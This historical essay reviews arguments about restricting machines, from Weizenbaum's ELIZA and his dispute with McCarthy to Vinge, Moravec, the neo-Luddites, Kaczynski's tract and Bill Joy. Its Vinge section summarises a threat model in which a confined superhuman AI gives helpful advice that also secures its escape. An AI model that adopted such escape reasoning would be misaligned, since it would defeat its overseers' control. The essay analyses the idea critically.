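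Good's condition that the machine be docile also conflicts with his opening sentence, in which he claimed that survival depends on building it early. If survival depends on having the machine early, people should hurry, but if a machine that is not docile would be a disaster, they should take as long as they need to make sure it is docile. Choosing between the two requires comparing the dangers of going without the machine with the dangers of getting it wrong. Good was writing during the Cold War, when it was easy to believe that humanity might not last long without help, but he did not compare these dangers.

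In 1998, in his early eighties, Good wrote in an unpublished autobiographical note that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction" in his sentence about the survival of man. He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. James Barrat quotes the note, which Good wrote in the third person, in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

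The note is brief and contains no new argument about machines, so it is weak evidence that the earlier claim was false. It does show that the man who had argued most emphatically for haste no longer believed his own case. He had also become more pessimistic about what people could do. He gave no reason why rival countries could not agree to stop, but if he was right that they could not, asking them to would be pointless.

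## Joseph Weizenbaum on what computers should not be made to do (1976)

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked his colleagues to leave certain work to people, even where a computer might do it well. He cared more about what an individual programmer could refuse to build, whereas Good came to think that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop intelligent machines.

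Weizenbaum worked in computing himself. According to Pörksen's biographical sketch in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he fled Nazi Germany in 1936, at about thirteen, because his family was Jewish. He designed a computer system for the Bank of America in 1955 and became a professor at MIT in 1963.

### ELIZA

Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that typed replies to sentences a user typed. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first chatbot. Weizenbaum explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (1966).

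1. The program searched the sentence for keywords on a list. If it found several, it took the one with the highest rank.
2. A rule attached to the keyword split the sentence into parts.
3. Another rule fitted some of those parts into a ready-made reply, after swapping words such as "my" and "your".
4. If the sentence contained no keyword, the program used a stock remark such as "Please go on", or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

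If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program applied a rule that matched "you", then any words, then "me". It dropped the opening words, kept "hate", and asked what made the user think it hated him. It would have treated a made-up verb the same way.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules made it imitate the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because it hid the program's lack of knowledge. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

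People confided in ELIZA anyway. Korducki and many others retell the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months but asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He wrote in the book that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage that Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes. "Delusional" may be too strong for the secretary, at least, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking the diary is a person.

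Some doctors saw a use for such programs. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had worked with Weizenbaum, and two colleagues described a similar program. They wrote that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour" (quoted in Khullar, *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?*). They intended the therapist to help design and run the system, and so become "a much more efficient man", rather than be replaced.

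This appalled Weizenbaum more than the secretary's request had. He wondered how psychiatrists saw their own work with patients if they could mistake a parody of one interviewing technique for a human encounter. But Colby's side had a serious argument, which the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* presents by asking whether a machine should act as a therapist even if the alternative is no help at all.

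### Can and ought

Weizenbaum distinguished between whether a computer can do a task and whether it ought to. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. But in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he says computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum set no upper limit on machine intelligence. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes that he was willing to think of a sufficiently advanced computer as a kind of animal. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien in human affairs, because it would not have learned about life by living as people do. It could calculate, but he did not want it to make choices that call for human judgement.

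In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, written for a medical journal, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reduced Weizenbaum's argument to three steps, roughly as follows: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language; therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan doubted that the first step was as simple as it looks, since voting, for example, treats people as anonymous units and most of us want it to.

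The second step is a claim about what computers can't do, so the line between "can" and "ought" is less clear than Weizenbaum made it. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT, noticed this after a seminar with him. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Kuipers argued that computers were unsuitable as judges or psychiatrists for technical rather than moral reasons. If he was right, the prohibition would no longer apply once somebody built a machine that understood people well enough.

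Another of Weizenbaum's arguments would hold even for such a machine. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he complained that when a large computer system produces a decision, no human is responsible for it any longer. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* credits him with foreseeing how hard it would be to contest such decisions. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons, appeal against them, and blame the judge if they are bad. This is a reason to want a human judge even if the computer makes fewer mistakes, though it applies less to therapy, where the patient can walk out.

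Wiener had worried that a programmer might not understand his machine's moves in time to stop it. Weizenbaum thought many large programs were already beyond anyone's understanding, and that managers and doctors used them as an excuse not to feel responsible. Buchanan agreed that this was a great shortcoming, but concluded instead that programs should be able to show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, and that managers should be willing to overrule them.

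### The work he wanted people to renounce

Weizenbaum called some projects "obscene", meaning that the thought of them should disgust any civilised person. His example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, which he considered an attack on life itself.

Weizenbaum put in the same class any project to substitute a computer for a human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". This included Colby's automated therapist, which he rejected as immoral whether or not it would work.

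He also objected to work that could easily be seen to have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". He thought researchers should avoid such work, or at least think very carefully before starting it, and should pursue it only if it met a pressing human need that nothing else could readily meet. His example was speech recognition. The Defense Department was paying for much of the research, and he thought the chief sponsor saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield. He also expected governments and other large organisations to use speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls.

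The rule about side effects is far too broad. As Buchanan pointed out, almost any interesting research on energy, transport or communication has effects that nobody can foresee. Asking whether the work meets a pressing need narrows the rule, but people often discover what an invention is good for only after they have it.

Weizenbaum wanted other scientists to consult their own consciences and find the courage to refuse. He proposed no law, treaty or committee to enforce his limits, and Stephen Downes quotes his admission that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself". Wiener had likewise refused to share his missile paper, and Bill Joy would later call for a scientists' oath. When people said that somebody else would do the work anyway, Weizenbaum replied that belief in inevitability was "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". This is a fair reply to someone looking for an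 excuse, but it does not answer the competition argument.

Weizenbaum's modesty about his own judgements is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he wrote. If every civilised person ought to feel disgust at a project, the judgement applies to everyone, including Colby. Private conscience is also a weak safeguard. Buchanan observed that we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it does not necessarily make us feel safer.

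Weizenbaum's argument does not require machines to surpass humans. He was alarmed by ELIZA, which was much less impressive than Samuel's checkers program. An off switch would not prevent the harm he feared, because it would come from machines that worked as intended, for users who were glad to have them.

### "An Unreasonable Book"

The angriest reply came from John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named the field of artificial intelligence. In a March 1976 draft of his review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, and that he used computer science to support Lewis Mumford and other critics who thought the scientific worldview morally wrong. Weizenbaum answered on 16 April, and McCarthy wrote a rejoinder two days later. They argued over five claims that McCarthy found in the book.

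McCarthy misread Weizenbaum as saying that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own statement that he could see no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. In his rejoinder, McCarthy responded to the claim that computers must remain alien by citing people who are deaf and blind but develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that a mind can do without much of the usual sensory experience. But these people still have human bodies and grow up among other humans, which Weizenbaum thought a computer would not.

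Weizenbaum accepted as his own the second claim, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. McCarthy replied that obviously computers should not do what nobody should do, but he saw no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does terrible harm to the patient. McCarthy said that in that case it doesn't cure them, and his was the better argument. Once both men count the damage as part of the result, they still have to find out whether machine therapy does damage of this kind.

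Weizenbaum feared that computer psychotherapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of humanity would do ruinous harm to the culture. Researchers could look for the effect on patients. The effect on a culture is much harder to detect, and the ordinary medical tests for efficacy and side effects, which McCarthy thought sufficient, would miss it. In his review, McCarthy compared the objection to the old religious horror of dissecting the human body. The comparison is a good one, because people have learned to regard the body as a mechanism without ceasing to respect one another, but dissection did not require patients to confide in the person doing it, as therapy does.

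In practice, McCarthy and Weizenbaum agreed more than they seemed to. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) said there was no computer therapist he would support, and that work on one was premature until scientists understood the mind better. Weizenbaum, however, wanted to give up the idea for good.

The next two claims McCarthy attributed to the book were that science was to blame for a wrong view of life and that it was not the main source of knowledge. Weizenbaum replied that any system of thought impoverishes people's view of the world if they treat it as the only legitimate one. He asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know who his father was. McCarthy admitted that he had misstated his position and instead called science the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, but said he was not satisfied with that either.

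Finally, McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of calling certain people and institutions bad in the book. Weizenbaum replied that he would call very few people bad, such as Hitler and Himmler, but that he did think the Defense Department was bad on the whole. McCarthy offered to stop defending the department if Weizenbaum would stop attacking it. McCarthy also agreed to omit or clarify a remark about the book's debt to the "new left", the radical movement of the 1960s, after Weizenbaum compared the remark to calling someone a "commie". But that September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that McCarthy did not seem inclined to change his review.

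McCarthy made a stronger objection outside his list. He asked how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity, since Weizenbaum had not defined the word clearly enough to tell. McCarthy feared that activists who wanted the power to approve or forbid research would exploit so vague a word. Weizenbaum had not asked for that power, but he could not control how others used his words. The vagueness was partly deliberate. When writing about recombinant DNA research, Weizenbaum had asked why the obligation to protect life needed explaining at all. Buchanan answered that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions about research if scientists give no reasons for halting it, and this seems right.

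The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), rereading the whole book more than forty years later, also found it sweeping and contradictory. McCarthy was still arguing with Weizenbaum in 1986. He began *Reply to Weizenbaum* by correcting a spelling, and said he had already discussed these views "at more than sufficient length".

### What became of the uses he named

People have since built nearly everything on Weizenbaum's list. Surgeons have connected computers to human brains as well as animal ones, and some paralysed patients can now move a cursor by thinking. Few people now find this disgusting, which suggests that disgust at a proposal is a poor guide to how people will judge the result.

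Weizenbaum was right about the surveillance. In 1976 he pointed out that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted cables and telexes, and argued that only technical limits kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which The Intercept published in 2015, described the agency's systems for turning speech into searchable text. But Weizenbaum saw no pressing need for speech recognition, which now provides captions for deaf people and lets people who cannot type use a computer.

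Automated therapy arrived more slowly. The Independent reported an early version in which about forty patients with an anxiety illness telephoned a talking computer in Wisconsin. Some did as well as patients on medication or in counselling, and the computer referred doubtful cases to a doctor. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in 2023, the company's head of safety described "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with it about stress, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. The product combined speech recognition with something close to therapy, two of the uses Weizenbaum had most wanted to prevent.

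In March 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. Over four weeks, users with depression improved considerably more than people on a waiting list. This is good evidence on the question McCarthy asked, though a waiting list is a weak comparison. A four-week trial could hardly test Weizenbaum's fear for the culture.

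That August, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy but allowed therapists to use it for administrative work. Therapy was one of the uses Weizenbaum had singled out, though he had asked only for individual refusals, not a legal ban. State officials defended the law mainly as a way to protect patients from bad treatment, a reason McCarthy could have accepted.

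## The 1990s: Vinge, the neo-Luddites and Kaczynski

Weizenbaum distrusted people who called a technology inevitable, because he thought they were excusing themselves from a decision. In the 1990s some of the best-known forecasts of superhuman machines presented them as inevitable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

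Vinge called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ideas about the future would be useless beyond it. The mechanism is Good's intelligence explosion, but Vinge complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### Vinge's case against a ban

Vinge asked whether people could avoid the Singularity. His answer has five steps.

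1. Superhuman intelligence is possible, and if computer hardware goes on improving at its usual rate, people will be able to create it within about thirty years.
2. Each advance in automation along the way gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it.
3. Anyone who forbids such an advance therefore only lets someone else get it first.
4. So if superhuman intelligence is possible, somebody will create it, even if every government is afraid of it.
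5. Once it exists, its makers will not be able to confine it.

The first step is an empirical guess, as Vinge recognized. He knew that the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines. Some researchers also suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, which meant that the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Vinge said that if the doubters were right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Computers kept improving, and his guess looks much better in 2026 than it did in 1993.

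The third step is also an empirical claim, although Vinge presented it as nearly self-evident. He cited Herbert's *Dune* for the idea of a law against thinking machines, and replied that such a law "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But he had just supposed that all the governments of the world were in deadly fear of these machines. If they all wanted to stop, that "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a private group that hid its work. Whether either could succeed depends on verification, which he did not discuss. A project that needs a building full of computers is much harder to hide than one that needs only a desktop machine.

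According to Vinge, the final machine will not obey whoever builds it, so the winner of the race may gain nothing. His argument still holds because the earlier machines do benefit their builders, and nobody can be sure which improvement will be the last safe one. He imagined the researchers protesting afterwards that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they were only adjusting some parameters.

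The engineer Eric Drexler had hoped to use such machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge doubted that confinement would work. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and argued that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also lead to escape. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. No treaty would change what a clever prisoner can do, but the objection to rules would be much weaker if the rivals had to follow the same ones.

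Vinge admitted that he would sometimes rather view these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Instead of a halt, he suggested more work on computers that extend human abilities, so that people might become superhuman themselves. He had hoped this approach would prove clearly safer but conceded that it had not.

### Robots and marsupials

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also expected machines to supersede people, but he liked the idea better. In *Mind Children* (1988) he looked forward to a world in which humanity's "artificial progeny" had usurped it.

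In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) used the human retina to estimate when computers could match the brain. He compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching it would take a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain, equivalent to about ten thousand supercomputers. Since computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years, he thought the hardware would be ready in less than fifty years. He expected robots with the abilities of reptiles by 2010, mammals by 2020, primates by 2030 and humans by 2040.

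This is also an empirical guess, and it is less certain than it looks, because a fast enough computer still needs the right software. Moravec thought robots would master seeing and moving first and language last, but computers became fluent in language years before anyone sold a robot that could do general housework. He may still be roughly right about the date.

Moravec's best-known argument for what would follow comes from biology. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage from his later book *Robot* about South America when the sea still separated it from North America and it had marsupial equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems came south and eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

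Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, without needing to attack anyone. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life.

Moravec recognised that humans, unlike the marsupials that faced the placentals, would have built their competitors and could tax them. He said taxes on the robots' work might support people in luxury, perhaps for a long time. In the 1993 essay he had proposed gradually lowering the pension age towards birth, so that the whole human race could retire. He also wanted laws built into the robots' programming. Anyone who wished to become a superhuman robot would have to give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth.

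These rules are strict, given that Moravec thought progress irresistible, and competition threatens them too. He warned that communities that taxed robot companies too heavily would drive them away. If voters could still maintain the taxes and keep superhuman robots off the planet, it is hard to see why they could not have stopped people from building the robots.

He also used the dependence argument. In a 1995 interview, included in an archive of predictions at Elon University, he said that if people reversed the evolution of technology, "most of us would starve". He was probably right, but his argument, like Bragg's in 1928, justifies keeping only the machines that people already rely on.

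Weizenbaum, whom Elon University also quotes, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison does not help in judging the forecast, but the two men mainly disagreed about whether such a future would be good. Moravec regarded the robots as humanity's children, and parents do not usually mind if their children outlive them. The analogy is weaker if the robots would make food unaffordable for humans, which most parents do not expect of their children.

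### Six technologies to dismantle

The neo-Luddites thought people could stop, and wanted them to begin with machines already in use. In March 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990) in the *Utne Reader*, an American magazine. She regarded the original Luddites as thoughtful people defending their communities, and she called on readers to dismantle six kinds of technology:

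- nuclear technologies, because they cause disease and death at every stage of the fuel cycle;
- chemical technologies, because they produce synthetic, often poisonous substances and lasting waste;
- genetic engineering, because it creates mutagens (agents that cause mutations) that might escape;
- television, which she called a centralised "mind-controlling force";
- electromagnetic technologies, whose radiation she blamed for stress and disease;
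- computers, because they harm the people who make and use them, strengthen central political power and cut people off from direct experience of life.

Glendinning insisted that neo-Luddites were not against technology as such. She favoured solar, wind and water power, and tools that their users could understand and help to design. Her main principle, taken from the critic Jerry Mander, was that no technology is neutral, because people build each one to serve particular interests. By this reasoning, someone who says "I couldn't live without my word processor" is considering only what the machine does for its owner and overlooking what happens to the workers who make it.

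The point about word processors is fair, but the list is much too broad. Synthetic chemicals include most modern medicines. Glendinning did not define electromagnetic technologies, and a wind turbine that generates electricity seems to be one. She also gave little evidence for the harms, some of which are well established, such as toxic waste, and others speculative, such as disease from everyday radiation.

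Like the Luddites, she objected to what machines were already doing to people. She did not complain that computers might one day think, and they would still be on her list if they never became intelligent, so her case does not depend on whether Vinge was right.

Unlike the Luddites, though, Glendinning had no means of enforcing her demands. She praised the courage of protesters such as the woman who attacked a military computer at Vandenberg Air Force Base with a crowbar and a cordless drill, but she did not say who would dismantle the world's computers or what would happen to a country that went first. Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites* describes the manifesto as preparation for a fuller statement of the movement's goals, which may explain the omission. When Glendinning (2012) republished an adapted version online in *technology is political*, which she called "a book-blog mired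 in irony", computers were still on the list of technologies to dismantle.

### A bet on collapse

Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer, expected industrial civilisation to bring itself down. In 1995 he published *Rebels Against the Future*, a history of the Luddites, and Kevin Kelly interviewed him for the technology magazine *Wired*. At the end of the interview, Kelly bet him $1,000 that the world of 2020 would not be even close to the collapse Sale described. According to *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021), to win, Sale needed three disasters to converge: a global currency collapse, significant warfare between rich and poor, and environmental disasters of some size.

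William Patrick, who had edited books for both men, held the cheques and gave his decision on 31 December 2020. He awarded the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and record heat. Kelly easily won the economic round, since the leading currencies were sound and the American stock market was near a record despite the pandemic. Patrick called the round on rich and poor a toss-up, with an edge to Sale. Sale needed to win all three rounds, so Kelly won the bet, but Patrick called it "a squeaker" and not much cause for celebration. Kelly then offered to bet double or nothing on 2045, but Sale did not accept.

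The result counts against Sale's forecast but has little bearing on whether anyone should halt or dismantle a technology. Sale could have been wrong that industrial society would soon fall and still right that it does people more harm than good. Someone who dislikes a system also has more reason to campaign against it if it won't soon collapse by itself.

### Kaczynski's bombs and his tract

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics teacher at the University of California, Berkeley, lived alone in a cabin in Montana and wanted to bring about the collapse of industrial society. According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), his bombs killed three people and injured twenty-four over seventeen years, beginning in 1978. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, a computer shop owner; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist.

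In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop his terrorism if *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post* published his 35,000-word tract. The director of the FBI and the Attorney General approved publication, hoping a reader would recognise the author. The Washington Post (1995) printed it on 19 September, and Poynter (2015) reports that the two newspapers shared the cost. Kaczynski's brother David came forward with letters that matched the tract's style. Agents arrested Kaczynski on 3 April 1996, and he pleaded guilty in January 1998.

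Kaczynski got his readers by killing people, and the murders lend his arguments no support. Writers from Butler to Weizenbaum had made several of the same points without hurting anyone. Two of his arguments still bear directly on whether people can restrict machines.

The first takes up only a few paragraphs of the tract. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, and considers two possibilities.

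In one of Kaczynski's scenarios, the machines make their own decisions. He expects people to let machines decide more and more because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for humans to make. He does not expect people to hand over power deliberately or the machines to seize it. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", a word Wiener had also used in 1964.

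In Kaczynski's other scenario, people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems. The elite no longer needs the labour of the masses, so it can kill them, reduce their birth rate until they die out, or keep them comfortable and harmless. Kaczynski compares people kept this way to domestic animals, much as Butler had.

Kaczynski's account of drift is convincing because it requires no hostile machine, and each person who defers to a machine may be right to do so. But the drift is less automatic than he suggests. A hospital or an army can, at some expense, keep people in practice at decisions that machines usually make, just as Forster's underground society could have trained more repairers. Competition makes that expense hard to bear, and the tract would be stronger here if he had said so.

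Kaczynski and Moravec both expected machines to make most human work unnecessary, but they disagreed about the political result. Moravec thought the majority would vote itself a share of the proceeds, because the vote was one of the few advantages people would retain. Kaczynski thought better techniques of control would leave the majority with no real power against the elite. Workers have often won concessions by threatening to stop work, and neither man shows how much influence a vote would give people once that threat was empty.

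Kaczynski wants industrial society destroyed whether or not artificial intelligence succeeds. He also considers a future in which it fails, and finds that nearly as bad.

### All or nothing

His second argument is that people cannot give up only part of modern technology. Modern medicine, for example, needs chemistry, physics, computers and a rich economy, so nobody can keep the medicine and discard the rest. New technologies also stop being optional. Nobody had to buy a car at first, but cities spread out until many people could not get to work without one. He says laws are no protection because they eventually lapse while the technology remains available. He concludes that overthrowing the whole system would be easier than permanently restraining any one part, since people will sacrifice far more for a revolution than for a regulation.

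The example of medicine shows that some technologies depend on many others, but not that all of them do. Hospitals need a chemical industry, but that industry can exist without producing nerve gas. Many of the things people most want to ban are, like nerve gas, end products that they could give up without losing much else.

Sale was also wrong to predict that the ozone hole would make Australia unliveable. Governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, industry found substitutes, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Kaczynski conceded that a rational plan might one day settle environmental problems, because solving them was in the system's interest, but he denied that preserving freedom was.

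Kaczynski chose genetic engineering as his example of a technology that no code of ethics could hold back, but the evidence there is mixed. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, other scientists condemned him and a court in China sent him to prison. The restriction did not stop him, but it remained in force after he broke it. Restrictions on biological weapons and on some experiments with recombinant DNA have also partly worked.

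None of these restrictions is permanent, as Kaczynski could object, but neither is his own remedy. He says the greatest danger is that people would start rebuilding industry within a few years of the collapse, and he wants revolutionaries to prevent this by destroying the factories and burning the technical books. Butler's Erewhonians did both, and a later king repealed their ban on machines to please his wife. Industry would also have to collapse everywhere, or the countries that kept theirs would dominate the rest. A restriction that lasts fifty years may be well worth having if people use the time to make the technology safer.

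Kaczynski's example of the car supports the early, partial restrictions he dismissed, because a machine gets harder to give up the longer people rely on it, as Butler's professor had seen.

Kaczynski admits that a sudden breakdown of industrial society would kill many people, because the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. He answers that a later collapse would kill even more, but this argument works only if a collapse is coming anyway. He also says that many people value freedom and dignity above a long life. That might justify someone in risking his own life, but it could not justify killing Scrutton, Mosser and Murray, or starving millions of people who had never agreed to the exchange.

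Most neo-Luddites rejected both Kaczynski's methods and his all-or-nothing demand. The historian Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, thought a neo-Luddite could enjoy films and electricity, and he wrote his essay on a word processor while worrying that dependence on computers would end in disaster. Sale found Kaczynski's tract "ill-argued" but, according to Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back*, wrote that the two of them shared "a great many views". In April 1996, the month Kaczynski was arrested, neo-Luddites met in Barnesville, Ohio, and issued a statement, quoted in *Neo-Luddism*, calling their movement one of "passive resistance". Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* reports that one man there stood up and confessed to working for an engineering firm, and that nobody treated him as an enemy.

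Joy came across Kaczynski's passage on machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It troubled him before he turned the page and saw who had written it.

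## Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000)

Joy saw "some merit in the reasoning" of the passage even after he learned that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he did not think that calling Kaczynski a Luddite answered the argument. Joy set out his own version of the danger in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published as its cover story in April 2000.

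The essay made news largely because Joy wrote it. He grew up near Detroit, the son of two schoolteachers, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011). At Berkeley he led the design of a version of the Unix operating system. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, describes its spread as an early example of software travelling almost like a virus. In 1982 Joy helped found Sun Microsystems, which built workstations and later created the programming language Java. He became Sun's chief scientist in 1998. He had also co-chaired President Clinton's advisory committee on information technology.

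Unlike Wiener and Weizenbaum, who were professors with doubts about their own fields, Joy helped run one of the companies building the Internet, and he published his warning at the height of the boom in their shares. WBUR's *The Future of Technology* (2003) attributed the attention his warning received to its coming from "the consummate technology guru". His reputation was a good reason to listen to him about computers, but much less of a reason to listen to him about genetics and nanotechnology, and Joy himself said that he entered the debate as a generalist.

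### From a hotel bar to a magazine cover

In the autumn of 1998 Joy and Ray Kurzweil spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference. Afterwards Kurzweil joined Joy and the philosopher John Searle in the hotel bar. Kurzweil thought people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle said this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone he respected argue that they were close. Searle's objection was little comfort, since a machine could take a person's place without being conscious.

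Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with their technology. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. He was most troubled by the passage by Kaczynski, about people drifting into dependence on machines or falling under a small elite that controls the machines. He began handing the book to friends and watching their faces as they found out who had written the passage. He soon added Moravec's story of the marsupials.

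Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, the co-founder of a supercomputer company, whose knowledge of science he respected more than anyone else's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is an odd reassurance, because Kaczynski had described just such a gradual change that people get used to, and Butler's professor had feared one in 1872.

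Joy does not discuss Butler, but the essay is linked to him through George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*. Joy quotes Dyson's remark that humans, nature and machines are players in the game of evolution, and that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines". The essay also draws on Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, rather than his earlier *Dune*. In the novel, a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease in revenge.

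Joy gave a short version of his case to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. An agreement with *Wired* kept the text out of the Academy's *Bulletin* until the essay had appeared. In the talk, Joy (2000) expected computers to be a million times more powerful by 2029, a date he changed to 2030 in the essay.

### Copies, knowledge and money

Joy's argument starts from self-replication. He thought that engineered organisms, molecule-sized machines and intelligent robots could all copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He knew a milder form of the problem from his own work on computer networks, where messages can multiply until they bring the network down. That harms only the machines, whereas a runaway organism would do damage in the physical world.

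He also thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would be much easier to misuse than nuclear weapons, which required rare materials and closely guarded information. Germ and chemical weapons programmes had also tended to be large. GNR would need no big plants or rare materials, so a small group, or one angry person, could cause destruction that had once required a state. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The Harvard Crimson reported that he spoke at Harvard that May, the day after the "I Love You" computer virus struck, and said that someone might soon distribute "a self-propagating bomb" as easily as the virus had spread.

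Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough goes too far. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but failed to kill anyone with the anthrax it sprayed over Tokyo. Growing and spreading a germ takes practical skill that nobody can get just by reading. But Joy was writing about the future, and attackers may well need less skill as the tools improve.

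Intelligent machines fit Joy's description worst. Companies build the leading AI systems of 2026 with billions of dollars' worth of specialised chips, in data centres that resemble the uranium plants of the 1940s more than a terrorist's garage. Once a company has trained a system, though, anyone who gets hold of the program can copy it, so Joy's worry applies after training.

Joy's point about money was sounder. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories and could, in principle, decide to stop. Corporations were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, under competitive pressure and for very large profits, and Joy observed that there was no profit in publicising the dangers. Each advance would also be small and sensible in itself, so there might be no obvious moment to object.

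Joy used the Manhattan Project as evidence that people find it hard to stop. Its scientists had feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some physicists thought it should end, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued against them. Joy suspected that the real reason the work continued was momentum, since the first test was close. He also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, George's father, who said of the decision to drop the bomb that "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

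Joy gives the war with Japan too little weight here. The army still had a reason to want the bomb, even if some of the physicists no longer did. But the example does show that people who start a project for one purpose cannot count on it ending when that purpose is gone.

Joy expected less warning than there had been before the atomic bomb. The bomb had required a huge final effort and a test in the desert, but the last step to a self-replicating machine or organism might be small and could come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal. He therefore wanted people to act before anyone could see the danger, even though they are hardest to persuade at that stage.

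### Gray goo

Joy's most famous example came from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build products atom by atom, including more assemblers. He supposed that an assembler could copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes. At that rate, one machine would become about 69 billion after ten hours, or thirty-six doublings. By his calculation, the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, unless they ran out of chemicals long before then.

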